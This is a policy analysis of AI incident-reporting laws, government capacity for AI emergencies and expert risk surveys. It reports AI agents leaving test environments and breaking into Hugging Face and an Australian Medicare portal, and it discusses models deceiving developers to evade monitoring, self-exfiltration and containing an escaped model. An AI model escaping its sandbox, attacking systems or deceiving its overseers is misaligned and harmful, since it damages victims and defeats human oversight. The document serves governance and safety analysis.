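- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

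The answers below are readings of the texts, and a court could disagree with some of them.

If an AI model gave expert help with a nerve agent attack that killed 200 people, its developer would have to report the attack in all three states. If the model helped plan a truck bombing that killed as many, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it, because conventional bombs aren't on the list of weapons and people directed the attack. But if the attackers had stolen the model's weights, a single injury would be enough to require a report. SB 1047 might have covered the truck bombing as a harm of comparable severity. Under the EU code, a signatory must report within ten days if its model's involvement led to even one death.

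The state laws cover **a cyberattack that costs $2 billion** if the model worked with no meaningful human oversight. They wouldn't cover the attack if a criminal directed the model at each stage. The cost must also come from property damage or loss, so a fall in the victim's share price doesn't count, and lost sales might not either. SB 1047 would have covered a human-directed attack on critical infrastructure if the model had supplied precise instructions.

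If a model copies itself to outside computers but harms nobody, the state laws do not require a report of the copying itself, because the removal of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The fourth category might apply if the model deceived its developer to get out. SB 1047 listed the "escape" of model weights as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The EU code lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights, and calls for a report within five days.

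The state laws can require a developer to report a model that deceives it during training, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, so a model that exaggerated its progress on a coding task might not qualify. The developer must also conclude that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which leaves much of the decision to the company that would have to report itself. A model partway through training may not yet have used 10²⁶ operations, so it might not legally be a frontier model.

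| Case | SB 1047 | The three state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 200 | Report | Report if the weapon was chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Report |
| Cyberattack that costs $2 billion | Report if it hit critical infrastructure, perhaps otherwise | Report if the model acted with no meaningful oversight | Report |
| Model copies itself out harmlessly | Report if it raised the risk of critical harm | No report, unless the model also deceived its developer | Report |
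| Model deceives its developer in training | Report if it raised the risk of critical harm | Report if it meets the narrow conditions | Probably no incident report |

The third case is the most troubling for anyone trying to prevent extinction, because the law doesn't require a report of an escaped model in that case until someone is hurt. For people who fear AI takeover, an escape that has hurt no one is the warning they most want governments to receive. The breach of Hugging Face in July came close to such an escape. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so SB 53 would have required a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and had shown a materially increased catastrophic risk.

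The original text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, counted a model's autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if the behaviour gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. New York dropped this broader rule when it adopted California's wording.

### Whether the thresholds carry extinction concerns into law

Some people see these laws as a way to address extinction concerns with the support of legislators who would never vote for a bill about extinction. In their view, a threshold of "more than 50 deaths" is an acceptable substitute for an explicit reference to human extinction.

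The bills' supporters and critics provide some evidence for this. The Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists groups worried that AI could "go rogue" among the supporters of SB 53. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained to SB 1047's author that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

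Supporters argued for the bills in public on more ordinary grounds. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* presents SB 53 as an attempt to write into law the recommendations of a working group convened by Newsom, and says governments need to know what frontier systems can do and how developers manage the risks. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign for SB 1047 also advertised help for start-ups and academic researchers.

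Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, also spoke of "a responsibility to confront the catastrophic risks" of AI systems (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor JB Pritzker said a few companies could escape accountability without guardrails and leave ordinary people to bear the costs.

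The speakers could be hiding a concern about extinction, but they could equally believe what they said. The laws make sense without that concern, because governments regulate aircraft and chemical plants to prevent accidents that kill 50 people, and nobody needs a theory about the far future to support that. SB 53's backers also included the Service Employees International Union, a large trade union, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, neither of which is an obvious supporter of a campaign about extinction.

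None of the American definitions or the legislatures' stated findings mentions extinction. SB 53's findings list "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks, while New York's refer only to "catastrophic risks". But New York adopted the same clauses as SB 53 on models that evade control or deceive their developers. The wording of those clauses suggests that legislators were concerned with more than terrorists and accidents.

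The claim is partly right, but the law covers concerns about takeover through its list of things a model might do, rather than through the casualty threshold. The threshold makes that list easier to defend as ordinary public safety, but it also excludes some of the events that matter most for preventing extinction, such as a model escaping without causing harm.

Laws can also use a threshold to limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

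### What a threshold misses

The phrase "single incident" leaves out harm that builds up over several incidents. Suppose terrorists used a model in 30 separate chemical weapons attacks, each killing 40 people. The attacks would kill 1,200 people in total, but none would cross the threshold. A model that stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies would take $2 billion without any one theft counting as catastrophic, unless a court treated the thefts as one incident. SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by covering a "series of cyberattacks".

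Gradual loss of control is even harder for these laws to cover. A government might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until officials could no longer understand or reverse them. No model would have evaded anyone, and there might be no incident that could be dated. The EU code comes closer to covering this because its definition of loss of control concerns people's ability to direct a model. But its signatories are developers, who may know little about how a government has come to depend on their product.

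The laws, like the threshold score used earlier to rank safety measures, don't distinguish between 51 deaths and human extinction. SB 53 lets a developer set several levels of danger in its own plan, so a company could demand much stronger precautions against a takeover than against a local attack, but the law doesn't require this. No formula ties penalties to the size of the danger either. A court can consider how severe a violation was, but only up to the $1 million limit.

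An AI takeover in which nobody died would probably still count, because the systems would be evading control and would surely take more than $1 billion in property. In this case, the damage threshold does more than the casualty threshold to help prevent extinction.

Someone trying to prevent mass casualties should want the laws to cover conventional attacks, human-directed cyberattacks and repeated smaller attacks, whereas someone trying to prevent extinction should first want to remove the injury requirement for incidents involving escaped models. Removing it would add little work for developers, since a developer that has lost its most valuable model will be investigating anyway.

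### Changes in the states and in Congress

New York could make part of that change without a new law. The office that will run the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and from 2028 its annual report must include any amendments it recommends. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it isn't required to review the casualty threshold.

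Other states may pass similar laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10²⁶ limit. The bill failed in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. Republican Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main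 subjects of the state laws.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a minimum instead. States could keep rules that protect people more than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revised version hadn't appeared by the end of the month. Under that version, New York could require reports of harmless escapes even if Congress didn't. Under the July wording, a company could argue that such a requirement was a new obligation and therefore void.

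The revised version is more likely to pass than it would have been a year ago. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, though it isn't yet clear what they will do about AI. Trump could still veto a bill, and his administration has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws.

Some supporters of state laws would rather have Congress handle the largest dangers. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said that states should handle issues such as fraud and children's online safety, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he opposed blocking state action for three years while Congress decided what to do, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

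## Government capacity for AI emergencies

A law can require a developer to report an incident within 72 hours, but the report achieves little unless someone in government reads it and knows what to do next. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government by email that one of its models had got into a government website. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

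Before an emergency, a government can test models to find out what they can do. During one, it needs a way to receive reports, and officials with the authority to isolate computers, stop a model or warn other countries.

### Testing models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Both started out testing models under voluntary agreements with developers and had no power to block a release.

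In a typical test, such as AISI's simulated attack on a company network, staff run the model repeatedly and record how often it succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. The results can help investigators in an emergency. If an attack needed more skill than any released model has shown, they would have reason to suspect expert hackers or an unreleased model.

Testing can also cause an incident. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the British institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July. Agents in a deliberately permissive cyber test had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute was able to contain the incident in about an hour because it ran the test and was watching its own network.

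### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody was watching closely enough when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). The first date comes from *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (The Straits Times).

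| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face |
| 26 May | Models under test reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| About 9 July | An agent tries to leave its test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| About 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible, and the two companies discuss the attack for the first time |
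| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

People familiar with the investigation told Satter and colleagues that Hugging Face had contained the attack, and the FBI had heard about it, before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI said their article had "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them. Once OpenAI knew, it was in contact with the US government, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

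Officials therefore had little chance to shorten the attack. The better opportunity came earlier, in the 46 days between 26 May and 11 July. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". If the company had been required to report near misses, a government office might have asked about them in June.

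### The Medicare portal

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released to the Australian parliament in November, show how the time was spent in the second case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into a Medicare statistics portal |
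| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

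The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least another 29 to send the email, and the government took the last nine. If Australia had had a 72-hour reporting deadline, running from 12 August, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. A staffed emergency contact could have saved most of the government's nine days. Even with both measures, about 57 days would remain, because the deadline would start only once the company had discovered the incident.

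Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion either. Albanese said the investigation would look at why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Who reports, and what they know

Reports could come from the developer, the victim or an outside researcher, who see different parts of an incident.

| Who reports | What they can see | Why they might not report |
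|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs of what its models did | It hasn't checked the logs, or fears the consequences |
| Victim | Damage to its own systems | It hasn't noticed, or doesn't know that AI was involved |
| Outside researcher | Traces left on public websites | Nobody has asked them to, and they can't see the logs |

Existing rules often require the victim to report an incident. CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes that Australia requires this of operators of certain critical infrastructure after cyber incidents. That would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because the victim didn't know it had anything to report. Relying on the developer has also failed. The Straits Times found that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after other people reported them publicly. A government therefore needs to accept reports from victims, developers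 and third parties, and compare them.

The wording of a report also matters. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff spent days checking whether it was real. They also needed to know whether the agent was still running, what else it had accessed, and whether OpenAI was using the same model elsewhere.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them, including one to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and another to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Mandatory reporting would be the most valuable part of the plan for a funder worried about extinction, because it would go further than the American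 state laws, which mostly apply only after someone is hurt.

The legislation isn't due until 2027, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the length of the deadline as unclear. Staffing is another gap. Williams (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reports that the head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from.

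### Whether responders need to know what is attacking them

In the first hours, the response to a cyberattack by an AI agent is mostly the same as the response to one by people. When an AI agent breached Hugging Face, the company removed it from its systems, rebuilt the damaged machines, replaced stolen credentials and told users to check their accounts, as Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes. These steps would also have been right against a human gang. By then Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an AI agent, but not whose it was. It thought someone might have misused a commercial model or an open-weight one, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026).

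Governments acted on even less information in October, when researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used in much of the web. Several governments temporarily closed their websites before they knew who might attack, according to Digi24's *„Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi”*.

The later steps differ.

| Later step | A person directed the model | The model acted unprompted |
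|---|---|---|
| Stop further attacks | Arrest the person and close their accounts | Halt the model wherever it is running |
| Look for other victims | Trace what that person did | Search the records of everything the model did |
| Prevent a repeat | Prosecute, and vet customers better | Retrain or retire the model, and cut its permissions |
| Find the evidence | Police and service providers have most of it | The developer has most of it |

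Patching the victim's systems belongs in both columns.

The Medicare case shows what the right column can add. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a criminal had used a customer account for the July attack, OpenAI would probably have closed the account and reviewed that customer's requests. Neither step would have led it to an internal agent that had looked up Australian health spending a month earlier.

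Responders can usually work for hours without knowing who or what caused a cyberattack, but they need to know within days. They need to know sooner if the attacker is a model that is still active or has copied itself, because it can move on to new victims while they clean one victim's computers. They also need to know quickly if they suspect another state. A government that mistook a runaway model for a foreign attack might retaliate, and people could die in a conflict that nobody intended. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes an exercise RAND ran on this problem. People playing senior American officials faced a cyberattack of unknown origin, and their choice of national response depended heavily on who or what had caused it.

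The agencies that would have to make decisions in an AI emergency are starting to look for both human and AI attackers. In October, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, listed the "unintended actions of AI agents" as a new threat in a report mostly about criminals and foreign states, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

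### Who can order a model to stop

In an AI emergency, governments have less direct authority than developers, who can stop any model on their own computers, or victims, who can disconnect their own systems.

The clearest use of government power so far came in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US government directive. Cyber Daily attributed the directive to national security concerns about foreign nationals using an advanced model. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, according to Fakti.bg's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*. The US government can therefore get a leading model withdrawn from customers quickly, but it did this with export controls, which are poorly suited to an agent misbehaving inside the company that built it.

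The European Union's AI Act is similarly limited. It lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but those measures apply to models on the market. In Australia, Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies, including security controls, rapid notification and independent evaluation. The list doesn't include a duty to halt a model when officials order it, although the planned regulator could impose heavy penalties afterwards. Ministers are also considering an offence of failing to prevent a model from causing harm. Penalties may make companies more careful, but they don't stop an attack already under way.

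Even a perfect shutdown power would not have helped on 12 July, because nobody knew which company to send the order to. To use such a power in time, a government needs to know which companies are running powerful agents and have a contact at each who can search the company's logs overnight. Both cost little compared with most of the measures discussed so far.

The power to halt models also matters more for preventing extinction than for preventing mass casualties. Officials can respond to most attacks directed by people by arresting the attackers, cutting off their accounts and protecting the targets. If a misaligned model is gaining power inside its developer's data centre, stopping it may be the only effective response, and the company may be reluctant to stop its most valuable project on weak evidence.

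### Plans for a model that has escaped

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides the problem into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor the agency detected the intrusion when it happened, and escalation was then slow in both organisations. The case did not test containment, because the agent had finished long before anyone looked.

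Containment is much harder once copies of a model are running on computers around the world. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer examined some extreme options: releasing another AI system to hunt the first one, shutting down parts of the internet, and detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He concluded that the existing tools might not be enough.

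These options bring preventing extinction into conflict with preventing mass casualties. Hospitals, water companies and food suppliers depend on electricity and the internet, so a wide enough shutdown could kill many people. Someone trying to prevent extinction might accept those deaths if the alternative were a permanent takeover, but someone trying to prevent mass casualties would need to believe that the model was about to kill even more people. The evidence in the first days would probably be too weak to show that. The developers of the hunting system would also have to be sure that it was aligned.

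Cheaper preparation avoids most of this conflict. Hospitals that can work offline for a week would cope better with a criminal attack, a misaligned model or a government's decision to cut the network. Barnett and Scher also advise planning the shutdown of an escaped system in advance, which is useful because officials who have rehearsed a narrow shutdown are less likely to need a broader one.

### Warning other countries

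In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Either government could use it to warn the other that a model was spreading, or to say that an attack coming from its territory was an accident, which might prevent retaliation.

Both messages depend on the government knowing what has happened. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington could not have explained the attack until about nine days after it began. On the Medicare timetable, it would have taken nearly three months. The channel will be only as fast as the reporting rules and company monitoring it relies on, so a funder who wants it to work might do best to fund those.

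A warning also requires a government to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a model, perhaps while that company is leading the AI race. The other government might suspect that the admission was a cover story for a deliberate attack. Logs that outside experts could check would make the warning more believable, but they could also reveal secrets about the model. Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting on human involvement in military decisions, which is a separate problem from how governments warn each other about a model that is out of control.

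A channel between two countries excludes other countries. Even Australia, a close American ally, learned about the Medicare breach from a company's email.

### Whether security institutes neglect misalignment

The British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, and CAISI dropped "Safety" from its name that June. The Commerce Department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks CAISI would assess when it announced the new name. People who fear AI takeover might reasonably worry that such bodies will focus on terrorists and foreign hackers and miss a model that is deceiving its developer.

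Some of the institutes' publications are consistent with that worry. AISI's study of open-weight models and the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 both measured how well models can hack. Such tests are useful for both aims, but they don't show whether a model would attack without instructions.

Britain's AISI has also worked directly on misalignment. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, and launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, AISI began studying how OpenAI's system had behaved. The charge of neglecting misalignment doesn't fit AISI well. It is more plausible for CAISI, judging by its brief, although the brief lists only examples and doesn't rule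 out other work.

Access may be a bigger obstacle than the institutes' priorities. The agents in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were running inside OpenAI, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Even an institute committed to studying misalignment might never test the model that causes an emergency if it tests only the versions companies plan to sell.

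## What expert surveys and forecasts show

Nobody can test most of these safety measures against a real catastrophe, so funders and governments choosing between them rely heavily on what experts expect. Since 2024, three surveys have come close to comparing the prevention of mass casualties with the prevention of extinction, but each leaves out a different part of the comparison.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

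*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how much harm AI might do between late 2025 and late 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

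The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and for a scenario in which governments and organisations made practical and cost-effective efforts to address them.

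| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The order within the table means little. The plausible range for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

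"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities", the risk at the top of the table, covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether a person misuses them or a misaligned system uses them unprompted. It therefore doesn't fit the usual division between misuse and misalignment, which gives some support to Ngo's proposal to drop that division.

Mitigations cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points and the risk from misalignment by 8. The study can't show that the same measures produced both cuts, so the results don't establish that both aims call for the same work.

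The main reason is that Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures. They described the second scenario in a single sentence because they feared that more detail would anchor people's answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. An expert on weapons could have been thinking of DNA screening, while an expert on misalignment could have been thinking of better oversight of AI agents. The raters also differed. 84 panelists claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment, so at least 41 of those who could rate misalignment could not rate weapons.

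The expected severity of all 24 risks, including discrimination and environmental harm, fell by similar amounts in the second scenario (0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale). Safeguards that stop a terrorist from making a pathogen don't reduce a data centre's electricity use, so some of the drop may reflect a general belief that effort helps. Risks that start higher also have further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate this effect from a real difference in how tractable the risks are.

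Some of the misalignment experts expected mitigation to do little. One wrote that current approaches would reduce the risk "by a relatively small amount", and another wrote that the field had no unified theory of how AI systems come to have goals.

### What counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study

The top level of the harm scale covers both "more than a million deaths" and "existential threat to humanity". An expert who expected misaligned systems to kill two million people would give the same answer as one who expected them to kill everyone, so the study can't show which mitigations help prevent extinction.

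The Delphi panel's 21% estimate is also a weak guide to the risk of mass casualties, because a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. The earlier forecasts of human-caused epidemics suggest that such cases may account for much of the 21%. The higher of those forecasts, 1.5% a year, comes to only about 7% over five years. The other two-thirds would have to come from cyberattacks, other weapons or financial losses, unless the Delphi panel was more pessimistic than the earlier forecasters.

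Saeri and colleagues' panel may well have been too pessimistic. They note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. But the panel answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some members would probably now give misalignment a higher figure.

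### The same measures against four risks

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; and bias and discrimination. This survey is the closest anyone has come to rating a fixed list of measures against several dangers. The experts were asked to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it.

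Incident reporting, which here includes sharing information about near misses and security threats, had the highest agreement overall, from 70% to 91% depending on the risk. The table shows the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed, both for incident reporting and for six measures similar to the kinds of work compared so far.

| Measure | CBRN | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | Bias |
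|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 91% | 91% | 72% | 70% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 84% | 68% | 51% | 66% |
| Checking who customers are | 70% | 62% | 53% | 39% |
| Advanced information security | 66% | 63% | 49% | 36% |
| Releasing powerful models in stages | 62% | 59% | 51% | 58% |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 46% | 42% | 32% | 34% |
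| Harmlessness training | 46% | 37% | 37% | 51% |

The experts were most hopeful about reducing CBRN harm. Averaged over all 27 measures, agreement was 70% for CBRN harm, 65% for critical sectors, 57% for bias and 52% for democratic processes. That is encouraging for anyone trying to prevent mass casualties, but it depends heavily on the assumption of a competent regulator. The experts were told to ignore failures of the kind seen with uncertified DNA suppliers and missed warning emails.

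The four rankings are also quite similar. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.91 between the rankings for CBRN harm and critical sectors, and 0.76 between CBRN harm and each of the other two. Reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release rank high on all four lists, probably because finding a danger early helps whatever the danger is. The measures whose ranks differ most are narrower. Restricting a model's capabilities had 75% agreement for CBRN harm but only 33% for bias, where just one measure had less agreement. Filtering ranks fourth for CBRN harm and twelfth for critical sectors.

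The survey didn't include loss of control among its four risks, so it has no ranking for AI takeover to compare with the CBRN one. The closest substitute is the ranking for disruption of critical sectors, since a misaligned system might attack power stations or banks. If the takeover ranking resembled that one, preventing mass casualties and preventing extinction would call for nearly the same measures. But the experts may have been thinking of ordinary hackers and faulty software. Audits and risk assessments, which are near the top of every list, would also be less useful against a system that could recognise a test and behave well during it.

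Registration of training runs and harmlessness training tied for last on the CBRN list, with 46% each. Registration is a weak form of compute governance, and harmlessness training is only one of many alignment techniques, so these scores don't show that experts reject compute governance or alignment research as a whole. A broader measure, about how much companies invest in safety relative to capabilities, had 79% agreement.

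The level of agreement also doesn't show how much experts think a measure would reduce the danger. An expert who thinks filters remove 5% of the danger and one who thinks they remove half can both agree that filters are effective. So the higher agreement on incident reporting (91%) than on filtering (84%) doesn't mean that reporting would save more lives. The ratings didn't account for cost either, so they can't replace the scores in the earlier invented example.

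At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was feasible. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, and company engineers might have been less sure. Three of the six researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither the small share of industry experts nor the researchers' affiliation is evidence of an error in the ratings.

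### Which research to fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a question closer to the one a foundation faces. They listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers rated about five areas each.

Raters scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

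| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with CBRN weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

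The foundation imagined at the start was choosing between a test of whether models help with viruses and a study of models that misbehave when unobserved. These projects fall in the areas ranked second and third, 0.03 points apart. The foundation shouldn't base its choice on that ranking, because only three people rated the CBRN tests. If one of them had rated their importance one point lower, the area's score would have dropped to 18.78, below the other four in the table. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional for this reason.

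The more useful finding may be that $10 million would achieve little in eight areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some were security engineering, such as access control and protecting the keys that unlock model weights. Others aimed at a deep understanding of models, such as drawing out a model's knowledge. These areas correspond closely to weight security and the harder parts of alignment research, which both matter a great deal for preventing takeover. A funder who picked projects by their promise score would tend to pass over them and fund tests instead, although O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security work.

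The survey defines importance by a low casualty threshold or, alternatively, a damage threshold. This has the same weakness as the thresholds in state law, because a rater who strongly agrees may be thinking of 150 deaths or of eight billion. The answers don't show whether a question about extinction would have lowered the score for testing whether models help with CBRN weapons and raised the score for testing for deception, or left the scores unchanged. The promise score also leaves out how neglected the work is.

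### How much of the danger is extinction

To move from mass casualties to extinction, a funder needs to know what share of catastrophes would end humanity:

extinction share = chance of extinction ÷ chance of catastrophe

In the earlier invented example, this share was half for takeover and a thousandth for misuse. Forecasts can give a rough check on those assumptions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered forecasts from specialists and superforecasters. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters there put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. The Delphi panel's five-year figures were 17% for a catastrophe from misalignment and 21% for one from weapons and cyberattacks, and the chance of each over a century is at least as high. The share of misalignment catastrophes that would cause extinction is therefore at most 3 ÷ 17, or about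 18%. For weapons and cyberattacks, the limit is 3 ÷ 21, or about 14%. Both shares can't be at their limits at once, because the 3% covers every way in which AI might cause extinction.

If the five-year risks stayed the same until 2100, at least one catastrophe of each kind would be almost certain, and both limits would fall to about 3%. The earlier calculation from Ord's estimate implied a share of about 11% for engineered pandemics.

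These limits are consistent with humanity surviving most catastrophes as the Delphi panel defines them, including those caused by misalignment. This makes the middle grade of loss of control, bad but containable, more important than the usual debate suggests. The ranking depends on whether misalignment has the larger extinction share, which the limits don't show. The limits also don't contradict the invented figure of one half, because that figure applied only to successful takeovers. A misaligned system that wiped out $100 billion of savings would be a catastrophe under the Delphi study's definition, even if it came nowhere near a takeover.

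Combining estimates from different panels is risky because the panels disagree so much. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Their own estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the top of that range. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since the tournament counted only events that would kill at least 800 million people, but the exact share is unknown.

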